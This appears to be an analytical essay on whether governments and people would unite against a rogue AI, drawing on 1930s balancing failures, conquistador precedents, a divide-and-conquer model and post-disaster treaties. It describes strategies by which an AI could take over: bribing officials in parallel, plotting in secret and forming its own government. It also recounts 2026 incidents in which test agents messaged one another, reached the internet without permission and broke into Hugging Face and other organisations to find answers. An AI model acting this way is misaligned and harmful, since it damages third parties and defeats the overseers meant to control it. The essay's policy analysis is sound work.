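Germany's neighbours had little trouble with the first two steps of a defence, noticing the danger and identifying its cause. Hitler announced conscription in March 1935, openly breaching the Versailles treaty, and a year later sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had agreed to keep demilitarised. Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia together had far more people and industry than Germany, but they failed to decide what to do.

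In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued that when several powers share an enemy, each may hope that the others will do the fighting. Christensen and Snyder called this buck-passing. Leaders are more tempted to do it when they think that defence has the advantage in war, because they expect an ally to hold out alone while they save money. If they think that attack has the advantage, as the powers did in 1914, they rush to an ally's side because it might collapse in weeks.

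Before the Second World War, France, Britain and the Soviet Union each relied on other countries to bear the burden of fighting Germany, and those countries were unable to do so. After the trench warfare of 1914–18, most leaders thought defenders had the advantage. France built the Maginot Line and counted on a long war that would give Britain time to mobilise. Britain spent on its air force and navy, and sent only four divisions to France in the first weeks of the war. Stalin made a pact with Hitler in August 1939 and expected Germany and the West to exhaust each other. Germany then defeated France in six weeks.

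Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006) uses domestic politics to explain underbalancing, his term for responding too little to a threat, or not at all. He argued that a state mobilises only if its leaders agree that there is a threat and how to respond, and if the government is secure enough and society united enough to bear the sacrifice. France in the 1930s met hardly any of these conditions. It changed government some twenty times in the decade. When German troops entered the Rhineland, a caretaker cabinet was in office with an election weeks away, and the generals told it that a response would require mobilising the country. Part of the French right feared French communists more than it feared Hitler.

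Christensen and Snyder's explanation implies that governments would stand aside if they thought a dangerous AI would be easy to contain later, or that the United States would deal with it. Evidence that containment is hard would bring them together. Schweller's explanation implies that such evidence might change little in a country whose parties had already taken opposite sides on AI.

Some states have sided with an aggressor for a share of the gains, which Schweller calls "bandwagoning for profit". When Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, Poland and Hungary each took a piece as well. Hitler then took the rest of Czechoslovakia and later invaded Poland.

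*Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* treats the value of delay as one of the main influences on whether states balance against a threat. Delay had some value for Britain in 1938, because by 1940 it had many more modern fighters and a working chain of radar stations. But by then Germany had also gained the Czech arms industry, and Czech-built tanks took part in the attack on France. Delay helps the side that is growing faster relative to its needs, and a rogue AI that could copy itself would probably be that side.

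The grand alliance formed quickly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Churchill, who had wanted to crush Bolshevism in its early days, promised Stalin help that same evening. Within three weeks, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed that neither would make a separate peace. In December, Japan attacked the United States, and Germany declared war on the United States as well. On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed a joint declaration against the Axis.

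So bitter ideological enemies can unite within weeks, which is a reason not to assume that the United States and China never could. However, neither of the alliance's two strongest members, the Soviet Union and the United States, entered the war by choice. Soviet trains were still delivering grain and oil to Germany in the hours before Germany invaded. An alliance that forms this late can work if its members survive the first attack with enough strength to fight. The Allies did so only because the English Channel, the Atlantic and Russia's size protected them, and some 27 million Soviet citizens still died in the war.

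### Conquerors and their local allies

Europe's wars were fought between similar states. Some writers on AI think the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where small groups of outsiders overthrew empires, are a closer parallel to a conflict with AI.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec empire ruled millions of people, many of whom resented paying it tribute, and it had never conquered the neighbouring state of Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés and then decided he would be more useful as an ally. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner. The Aztecs drove him out in 1520 and killed many of his men. That autumn smallpox struck the city and killed Moctezuma's successor. When Cortés came back to besiege it in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local troops.

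Francisco Pizarro had 168 men at Cajamarca, in Peru, in November 1532. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor a few years earlier, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, came to meet the Spaniards with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro's men ambushed them and seized Atahualpa. Peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, then joined the Spaniards, as did some supporters of the defeated brother.

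The Tlaxcalans did balance, but against the Aztecs, the hegemon they knew. Kaufman and colleagues make the general point that where there is more than one possible hegemon, opposing the old one may clear the way for a new one. Spain was also an ocean away, and Kaufman and colleagues add that a state may sensibly side with a strong but distant power against a weaker one next door.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a small force can sometimes take over a large region quickly. It can do so even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the region, quarrels internally, and has only moderately better technology and cunning than its victims. Afonso de Albuquerque, for example, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Malacca in 1511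 with around a thousand men. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI might not need to be vastly superior to humanity to take over.

Critics, including Matthew Barnett, replied that Kokotajlo had given too little weight to disease. He accepted part of this and added that the lesson may hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Albuquerque's career is his best evidence against the criticism, since the Portuguese brought no devastating epidemic to Asia.

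In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes that case on other grounds, arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority in these centuries. The Portuguese held forts and sea lanes that the great Asian land empires did not much want, and they deferred to those empires on land. He attributes European success in the Americas mostly to disease and local allies. The historian Matthew Restall likewise wrote in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the story of a handful of Spaniards beating an empire leaves out most of the people who did the fighting.

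People tend to remember the expeditions that succeeded, but a fair estimate of a small force's chances would have to count the failures too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in a fight between Spaniards in 1520, led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528. Four members of the expedition reached Mexico eight years later.

These objections weaken the claim that a modest technical edge is enough, but they give much less reason to expect people to unite. If the Spaniards were weaker than legend has it, their conquests depended more on local people fighting one another. An AI might also start inside the institutions it was trying to control, an opportunity Cortés didn't have.

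Humanity today has advantages that the Aztecs lacked. People build AI systems, can study them before releasing them, and still run the power stations. They have also been warned, whereas Moctezuma had no precedent for Cortés. The Inca ruler Atahualpa might have been more careful if he had known what happened in Mexico eleven years earlier.

### The arithmetic of divide and conquer

Park and Tegmark turned the old advice about standing together into a mathematical model. The opponents in it are both human. On one side is a "pro-human movement" that wants AI to assist workers without replacing them. On the other are the companies and investors who want to deploy AI without such limits. The model works like this:

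1. The pro-human side consists of *m* separate parts and its opponent of *n* parts. They fight a series of battles along a line, and each battle moves the front one place. The pro-human side wins the whole conflict if it gets *n* battles ahead, and loses if it falls *m* behind.
2. The opponent has *s* times the pro-human side's total strength. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, so the pro-human side wins any one battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*).
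3. The members can agree to merge into fewer parts. Each then pays a cost *c* at once, and anyone can veto the merger.
4. If their side wins, each member gains a benefit *b* every year from then on. Members discount the future at a rate *r*, which makes the whole stream worth *b*/(e<sup>*r*</sup> − 1) today.
5. A member therefore agrees to unite only if the rise in the chance of victory, multiplied by the value of that stream, is greater than *c*.

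Splitting has an advantage in this model, since every extra part is one more line of defence that the opponent must break. Against a weak or divided opponent that can outweigh the loss of strength in each battle. Park and Tegmark prove that against a strong enough one it cannot, and complete unity is best. Suppose, for illustration, that the opponent is united and twice as strong:

| Parts on the pro-human side | Chance of winning one battle | Chance of winning the conflict |
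|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 12.5% |

Merging four parts into one raises the chance of victory by about 21 percentage points. A member who discounts the future at 5% a year values the stream of benefits at about 19.5 years' worth, so unity is worth roughly four years' benefit to that member. Park and Tegmark list five kinds of member who would refuse to pay even when they should. Putting the same illustrative numbers into their formula shows how little each would give:

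| Member | Belief or attitude | Most they would pay, in years of true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-sighted | Accurate beliefs, 5% discount rate | 4.1 |
| Myopic | Discounts the future at 50% | 0.3 |
| Naive | Thinks the benefit is a tenth of its true size | 0.4 |
| Defeatist | Thinks the opponent is 100 times as strong | 0.1 |
| Complacent | Thinks the opponent has a hundredth of their strength | Nothing |
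| Collaborationist | Expects to gain if the opponent wins | Nothing |

Both defeatist and complacent members refuse to help because they think it won't change the outcome, either because the cause is lost anyway or because it is safe anyway. This makes campaigning difficult, since a warning strong enough to overcome complacency may make people defeatist.

The model also shows that current victims, such as illustrators who have already lost work to image generators, depend on future victims when the opponent is too strong to beat alone. Current victims have reason to join because they already feel the harm, but anyone whose job still looks safe can block the merger. In the example, a future victim will agree only if they believe that victory is worth at least a quarter of the cost of joining every year. Sympathy for the illustrators doesn't affect this decision, so future victims have to believe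 that they will be harmed next.

Because a single veto stops the whole merger, nobody can free ride as they could in a prisoner's dilemma. Park and Tegmark therefore describe groups that would fail to merge even without free riders. Real movements also have to deal with free riders, but they can often go ahead without the doubters, as the thirty or so Greek cities did.

Park and Tegmark call their historical evidence preliminary. They collected remarks by AI industry leaders that could encourage each of the five attitudes, such as Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They say the quotations do not prove any intention to divide people. They also describe Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter group that packaging companies and their associates set up. In their account, the group split environmentalists between those who wanted to pick up litter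 and those who wanted less packaging.

These examples fit the model, but they fit other explanations too. Ng may have meant what he said. Testing the model would require comparing movements that united with movements that did not, using some measure of what their members believed beforehand. Park and Tegmark do not make this comparison. Their proof is mathematically sound, and it is useful for showing which beliefs matter and in which direction.

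### An AI that makes offers

The same arithmetic applies if the opponent is an AI instead of a company, but the AI might be better at influencing the numbers. It could lower the perceived benefit of resisting by behaving well, or persuade people that resistance is hopeless. The simplest method would be to pay a few well-placed people, making *b* negative for them.

Human conquerors also bought help, but their means were limited. Qin had to pay its bribes in gold, and Cortés had to negotiate through interpreters, chiefly a Nahua woman named Malintzin, and could hold only so many conversations in a day. An AI running as many copies of itself could bargain with thousands of officials and executives at once, in their own languages, and offer software, research or military planning that it could produce with little effort. It might not need to ask for anything that looked like treason. For example,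 it could ask one company to keep a server running and one official to delay a decision for a month, without either knowing about the other. Public attachment to useful AI would make such favours easier to ask for.

The person taking the bribe can't be sure the AI will keep its word. Goldstein applies a standard theory of war to this problem in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Fighting is destructive, so there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer to war. But AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win and fail to reach a bargain. They may also fail because one side is growing stronger. An AI with a 30% chance of winning a fight today and an 80% chance in five years might accept 30% of what is in dispute now, but nothing would stop it from demanding 80% later. Humans who foresaw this might prefer to fight at once.

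Goldstein presents this as a reason to fear war between humans and AIs. It is also a reason why clever people might refuse to collaborate with an AI, since it would soon stop needing the people it had promised to look after. But this protection is limited, because the AI could pay them in advance, which requires no trust, and its promises would be fairly credible for as long as it depended on people to maintain its machines. Tlaxcala, for example, did not do badly under Spain, which needed its soldiers for later campaigns. It kept its own government and some privileges, though its people were still subjects of the Spanish king.

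AIs would also face collective action problems. Goldstein considers the objection that AIs could not wage a war without a government of their own. He describes how they might form one, starting with something as small as a strike at a company that employs them. They could then pool money for shared projects, vote online, and eventually collect taxes and set up a police force. He adds that they might not need a government, because loosely organised AIs could fight a guerrilla war, as human rebels do.

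Every stage of that would be visible, and people would have time to react. The AIs could avoid this by plotting in secret, but that would be a weakest-link task, since a single system could ruin the plot by reporting it to its developer. Developers could make such reports more likely by having differently trained systems watch one another and by rewarding those that report. This would help less if the systems shared goals, which Karnofsky thought reasonably likely where developers build them by very similar methods. But even copies of one model may develop different goals if their instructions and experience differ.

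However, disunity among the attackers may not save the defenders. The conquerors of Peru fell out over the spoils. Francisco Pizarro's brother executed Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, in 1538, and Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro three years later. The Incas' best chance had come in 1536, while Almagro was away in Chile with hundreds of men. The Inca ruler Manco raised a huge army and besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cuzco for months. The Spaniards held on with the help of Cañari and other Andean allies, who still preferred them to the Incas.

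## Do disasters lead to international action?

The Inca ruler Atahualpa never heard about the Spanish conquest of Mexico, but governments today learn of a disaster anywhere within hours. Many people who work on AI policy therefore expect governments to cooperate after a first AI disaster, if people survive it, even though arguments have not persuaded them to.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why some shocks change policy and others don't. He drew on 247 interviews with people in Washington who worked on health and transport. He concluded that big changes happen when three conditions hold at once: people see a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable, for instance because the public mood has shifted or a new government has taken office. He called such a moment a policy window. It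 soon closes, so it must be used by "policy entrepreneurs", people who have a proposal ready and have been waiting for a chance to push it.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, applies Kingdon's idea of policy windows to the release of ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in the two months after its launch in November 2022. Legislators amended the EU's AI Act, and several countries founded AI safety institutes, but the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only a non-binding declaration. Kingdon was studying a single government, whereas a treaty requires policy windows to open in many countries at about the same time.

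How often that happens is a historical question, and the usual examples look like this:

| Event | Time until governments agreed | What the agreement bound them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | Nothing |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 5 months | Report accidents that could affect other countries, and answer requests for help |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Almost 4 years | Nothing (a political declaration) |
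| Ozone hole, reported 1985 | 2 years, or 13 from the first scientific warning | Halve the use of the main ozone-destroying gases, and later end it |
| SARS, 2003 | 2 years | Report dangerous outbreaks quickly |
| Ebola, 2014 | No treaty | Nothing |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 5 years to adopt a treaty, which is not yet in force | So far, little beyond stronger outbreak rules |

### Three nuclear accidents

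On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The accident released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the power companies founded an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. Other governments asked for information and reviewed their own rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, began sending safety review teams to other countries in 1982, but only when invited.

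When a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet. Workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow admitted to an accident only after Sweden pressed it. Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September. The first obliges a state to report any accident whose radiation could harm another country. It took effect a month after its adoption and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The second obliges a state asked for help to reply promptly, but allows it to refuse.

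Preparation explains much of this speed. The Soviet Union and the Western powers already belonged to the IAEA, which had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The conventions also required very little, and neither obliged anyone to make a reactor safer or switch one off. Chernobyl's surviving reactors went back into service, and the last of them ran until December 2000. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety itself, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994.

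In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns, according to Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that safety standards for new plants would also apply to old ones, as World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* explains. Russia and the United States, which both had many old reactors, opposed the amendment. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reported that the treaty's members never voted on it. Instead, in February 2015 they unanimously adopted a declaration that endorsed the amendment's main ideas but had no legal force.

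Governments did far more alone than they would agree to do together. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and eventually closed the rest. Japan, which got almost 30% of its electricity from 54 reactors, had stopped them all by May 2012, though it later restarted some. So frightened governments can quickly shut down a technology they depend on. This is encouraging for an emergency AI shutdown in one country, but such a shutdown would be less effective against an AI that, unlike a reactor, can run elsewhere.

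### How the ozone treaty made joining pay

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry held off most regulation for a decade. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that set no limits, and two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was vanishing each spring. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich members to halve their use of CFCs by 1999, and later amendments turned the cut into a ban. Every country has since ratified it, and they have phased out 98% of ozone-destroying substances compared with 1990 levels.

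The treaty worked partly because companies could expect to sell substitutes, and the prospect of a treaty helped bring those substitutes about. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have them within about five years if regulation created a market. It began producing them on a large scale only after the treaty, although The Option Space describes profitable alternatives as already in hand before it.

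The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and then stop buying goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 10, and that it loses 0.5 in trade for every member that shuts it out. With 10 members, staying out costs 5, so the country stays out. Once there are more than 20 members, staying out costs more than giving up CFCs, so the country joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries.

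The trade rules thus turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The treaty also ensured that the first countries to ratify would not have to act alone, because it would not take effect until at least 11 countries, together using two-thirds of the world's CFCs, had ratified it.

Poor countries objected that rich ones had caused the damage to the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol gave poor countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund to cover the added costs of complying. The fund's first budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. Both had stayed out in 1987, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

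It helped that the treaty was a bargain for the strongest country. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had taken part, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. A government that expects AI to bring it enormous wealth or military power will not see a halt as a bargain. The nearest equivalent to DuPont's substitutes might be specialised AI that offered most of the benefits without the danger, but governments would have to believe it could do this.

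Trade restrictions might carry over better to AI. Only a few countries make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a coalition that included those countries could do serious economic harm to outsiders. The coalition would need those countries from the start, though, and a country that expected to win the AI race might accept the loss of trade.

### Pandemics and the lost month

The first cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, appeared in China in November 2002, but the World Health Organization (WHO) received no report until February 2003, according to *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Health authorities still stopped the virus that summer. In 2005 WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations, which they had been meaning to update for ten years. A government must now assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours and, if it could become an international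 emergency, tell WHO within another 24. The revised regulations are legally binding, although *The Option Space* plays down the revision because it was not a new treaty. The duty to report is much like the one governments accepted after Chernobyl.

WHO can also hesitate to use its power to raise an alarm. According to *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, Ebola in West Africa met the criteria for an international emergency in March 2014, but WHO did not declare one until August. The paper attributes the delay partly to WHO's overreaction to swine flu in 2009. A false alarm about AI might make officials similarly cautious about the next warning.

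WHO raised the alarm faster over COVID-19. Its emergency committee met on 22–23 January 2020 but was split. The committee met again the following week, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response, which ran an inquiry at the request of WHO's members, concluded in *COVID-19* (2021) that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency a week earlier.

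The inaction that followed was worse than the delay. Most governments did little until March, when WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal meaning in its regulations. Between the two announcements, reported cases outside China rose from 98 to about 37,000, doubling roughly every five days, though part of that rise came from wider testing. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and said it was lost because most countries did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* noted that the panel mostly blamed governments, not WHO.

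The emergency declaration was very public, but common knowledge of an alarm is evidently not enough to make governments act when they doubt that the danger will reach them or have no plan for it.

South Korea, Singapore, Vietnam and some other countries moved early and did much better. The panel credited this partly to SARS, which had led the worst-hit Asian governments to set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak. SARS had mainly prompted the countries that suffered from it to prepare.

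Sharing vaccines was harder than sharing information. COVAX, a scheme launched in April 2020 to buy vaccines jointly and distribute them fairly, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered about 910 million, according to the Washington Post's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). COVAX raised money slowly, so national governments placed their orders before it did. Then in April 2021, during a terrible wave of infections, India blocked exports from the Serum Institute to keep the vaccine for its own people. COVAX had been counting on the institute for up to a billion doses. A government with the best defences against a rogue AI might well keep them for its own people too.

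COVAX still did a lot of good. Gavi (2023) reports that it had delivered 1.9 billion doses by the end of 2022, and that researchers at Imperial College London estimated it had prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. COVAX, which Gavi helped to run, commissioned the estimate, but even a much lower figure would be a large achievement. Late cooperation helps in a pandemic because people keep catching the disease for years, but it may not help at all against an AI that is gaining power.

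WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The committee vote the day before was 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions (PAHO, *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). Russia, Italy and Iran abstained, and the United States took no part (IISD, *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*). The agreement states that WHO cannot order any country to ban travellers, require vaccination or impose a lockdown. Its most ambitious provision sets a target for participating manufacturers to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce in a pandemic.

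No country can sign the agreement until members settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that come from studying them. Many developing countries want guaranteed benefits in return for samples and genetic data. Under a proposal from the Africa Group, countries or regions would keep control of their samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. Pakistan's delegate said, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Countries without AI companies might also demand guaranteed benefits before giving up anything for a halt.

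Members missed the original deadline of May 2026 (WHO, 2026). In November they set a new target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement will take effect 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it, so it cannot be in force until more than seven years after the alarm of January 2020. More modest amendments to the health regulations took effect sooner, in September 2025. They created a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency".

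### Testing the five conditions

The Option Space concludes that a disaster is most likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions are already in place: a capable institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a solution ready to use. Rough judgements for the seven cases might look like this:

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Politics aligned | Solution ready | New binding duties |
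|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, at home | None |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Light |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | None |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Suspected | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Heavy |
| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Light |
| Ebola | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | None |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Light so far |

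A suitable institution existed every time, so this cannot explain why the results differed. Such an institution may still be necessary, and AI has none comparable to the IAEA. Without the IAEA, cold war enemies would have had to agree on who should host the talks after Chernobyl and whose experts to trust.

International action seems to depend less on a clear cause than The Option Space suggests. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs were responsible for the ozone hole over Antarctica. The decisive measurements, taken from research aircraft, came out two weeks later and helped persuade governments to tighten the treaty. Doubt about the origin of COVID-19 did more damage to cooperation, because it set the United States and China against each other.

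Political alignment fits the results in six of the seven cases, all but COVID-19. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best evidence that governments were aligned is often the agreement they reached, which is also the result that alignment is supposed to explain.

The Option Space chose well-documented cases that writers on AI often mention, so they are not a representative sample of disasters. Seven cases are also far too few to show which of the five yes-or-no conditions matter, since the conditions can combine in 32 ways. The paper calls its list a rough map, which seems right.

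How much an agreement demanded seems to have mattered at least as much as any of the five. Governments moved fairly quickly when they only had to promise to report an accident or an outbreak. They refused to bind themselves to refit old reactors, and they are still arguing about vaccines. The Montreal Protocol did demand more, but its drafters had to change what countries stood to gain and lose. A treaty on reporting incidents could plausibly follow an AI disaster within months. A halt agreed that quickly would go much further than anything governments agreed to after these disasters, though none of the disasters threatened everyone's life.

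### What would count as a warning shot from AI?

In August 2026 some advocates of an immediate halt to AI development proposed a list of tests for predicting whether an AI disaster would produce an effective response. The event has to be:

- likely enough to happen at all;
- early enough to leave time for prevention;
- visceral, so that people feel it;
- sudden, so that they do not get used to it by degrees;
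- unexpected, so that they reconsider what they believed;
- blamed on AI, whether or not AI was really responsible;
- followed by hostility to further AI development, and not by enthusiasm for it.

Governments also need a suitable policy ready, but the advocates did not score events on this, since it depends on preparation rather than the event.

A pandemic that someone created with an AI's help would easily be shocking enough to prompt international action. But people might not blame the AI, since its developer could lack records of the user's conversations or prefer to hide them. They might not become hostile to AI either, because it would probably help to find treatments. A severe pandemic could also keep governments busy for years while AI development continued.

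Military uses of AI are less likely to lead to international action. Armies keep many of them secret and introduce them gradually. The Pentagon's Maven system, which helps to find targets, dates from 2017 and has an estimated 80,000 users. An army that sees a rival's AI perform well is likely to want its own. Ukraine's general staff credits ground robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, which gives armies a reason to use them. Armed robots controlling a crowd in a rich democracy would be more shocking, but the public might blame the police or the manufacturer.

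Cyberattacks on vital services have drawn mixed responses. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which shut its pipeline as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was technically more impressive and cut off about 230,000 customers, but only for a few hours, and most people elsewhere soon forgot it. Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than technical skill. But years of warnings have made such attacks unsurprising, and the natural response is to buy AI for defence. If a hostile state were responsible, people would blame that state.

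The advocates concluded that it is quite plausible that no event will pass every test. There are good reasons to be less gloomy. They examined only cases in which people use AI as a weapon or tool, and left escaped AI systems and mass unemployment, the events most likely to turn people against AI itself, for later work. The tests may also be too strict. The ozone hole had no identifiable victims and was the latest step in an eleven-year argument, but it still helped bring about the most demanding treaty of the seven cases.

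There could also be many warnings. If ten events each had a 10% chance of producing an effective response, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 65%. This assumes the events are independent. If people became used to them, each new one would have less effect than the last.

Being ready may matter more than all the other tests combined. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. After COVID-19, governments did not jointly restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident was one possible cause of the pandemic. Politicians could be just as opportunistic after an AI disaster, pushing for a halt or for something useless.

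Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objects that the idea of a warning shot is circular in practice, because people are promising to believe in a risk once something has convinced them of it. Anyone can then decide that the latest event was not convincing enough. Mengesha's proposed public registry, with triggers stated in advance, would make this harder.

### Could leaders act without a disaster?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks that people who wait for a disaster are comparing AI with the wrong things. Politicians could put off dealing with reactor safety or CFCs because their own lives were not clearly at stake, and some acted only because the public forced them to. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians. Krueger argues that if they realise this, they will treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. He points out that governments understood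 what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one.

Krueger also thinks the main obstacle is inattention, which is easier to overcome than indifference. In more than fifteen years of following the subject, he has seen concern grow steadily, and very fast since the start of 2026. Smaller incidents and public statements by experts may therefore be enough to prompt action, and losing jobs to AI could turn voters against it even if no system escapes control.

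One objection is that most people form beliefs from what they have seen and felt, and a forecast of extinction is too abstract to move them. But a warning can be vivid without being a real event. *The China Syndrome* showed audiences what a nuclear accident might look like before the one at Three Mile Island, and a convincing film about AI might do something similar without a real accident.

COVID-19 is a difficult case for Krueger's argument because it put leaders in some personal danger. On 3 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, said he had been shaking hands with everyone at a hospital where he thought there were coronavirus patients. Five weeks later he was in intensive care. Krueger could fairly answer that the virus was never likely to kill most heads of government, and that Johnson plainly had not grasped the risk. But then leaders' response to AI would depend on whether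 they grasp its risk, and developers with a great deal of money at stake will be telling them it is under control.

Nuclear weapons are an even more awkward example. Governments did understand the danger early, and the United States responded by building the bomb before Germany could. After the war, Washington and Moscow both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they failed to agree on how and built tens of thousands of them. Similarly, a leader who believes AI could kill him may be most afraid of the AI his rival is building.

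## What happened after AI agents broke out in 2026?

Before 2026, people predicting how humanity would respond to an out-of-control AI had to rely on comparisons with pandemics, nuclear reactors and conquistadors. In the summer of 2026, several companies admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody was hurt, and the agents took little of value. But many people had expected events like these to prompt action, and enough of the dates are public to show who acted, how soon, and what they gave up to do so.

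### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several experimental models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May, and agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours before the end of May.

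On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team repaired the service and restarted the tests, but the managers in charge did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another.

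The tests measured how well models could attack software. Starting on 10 July, agents that were stuck on the problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. They ran programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

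Meanwhile, agents were getting deeper into OpenAI's own systems. A security alert on 19 July prompted the company to begin stopping the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and admitted responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis the same day, but Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the weeks in which its staff missed the warnings, though that account is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company.

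### Who found out, and when

Other companies soon made their own disclosures, which Ortutay lists in *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*. Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. By early September it had added a fourth case. Meta reported on 5 August that one of its models had hacked a company. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

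Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese announced on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics. The portal held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. The next day, OpenAI said its agents had also interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign of a breach.

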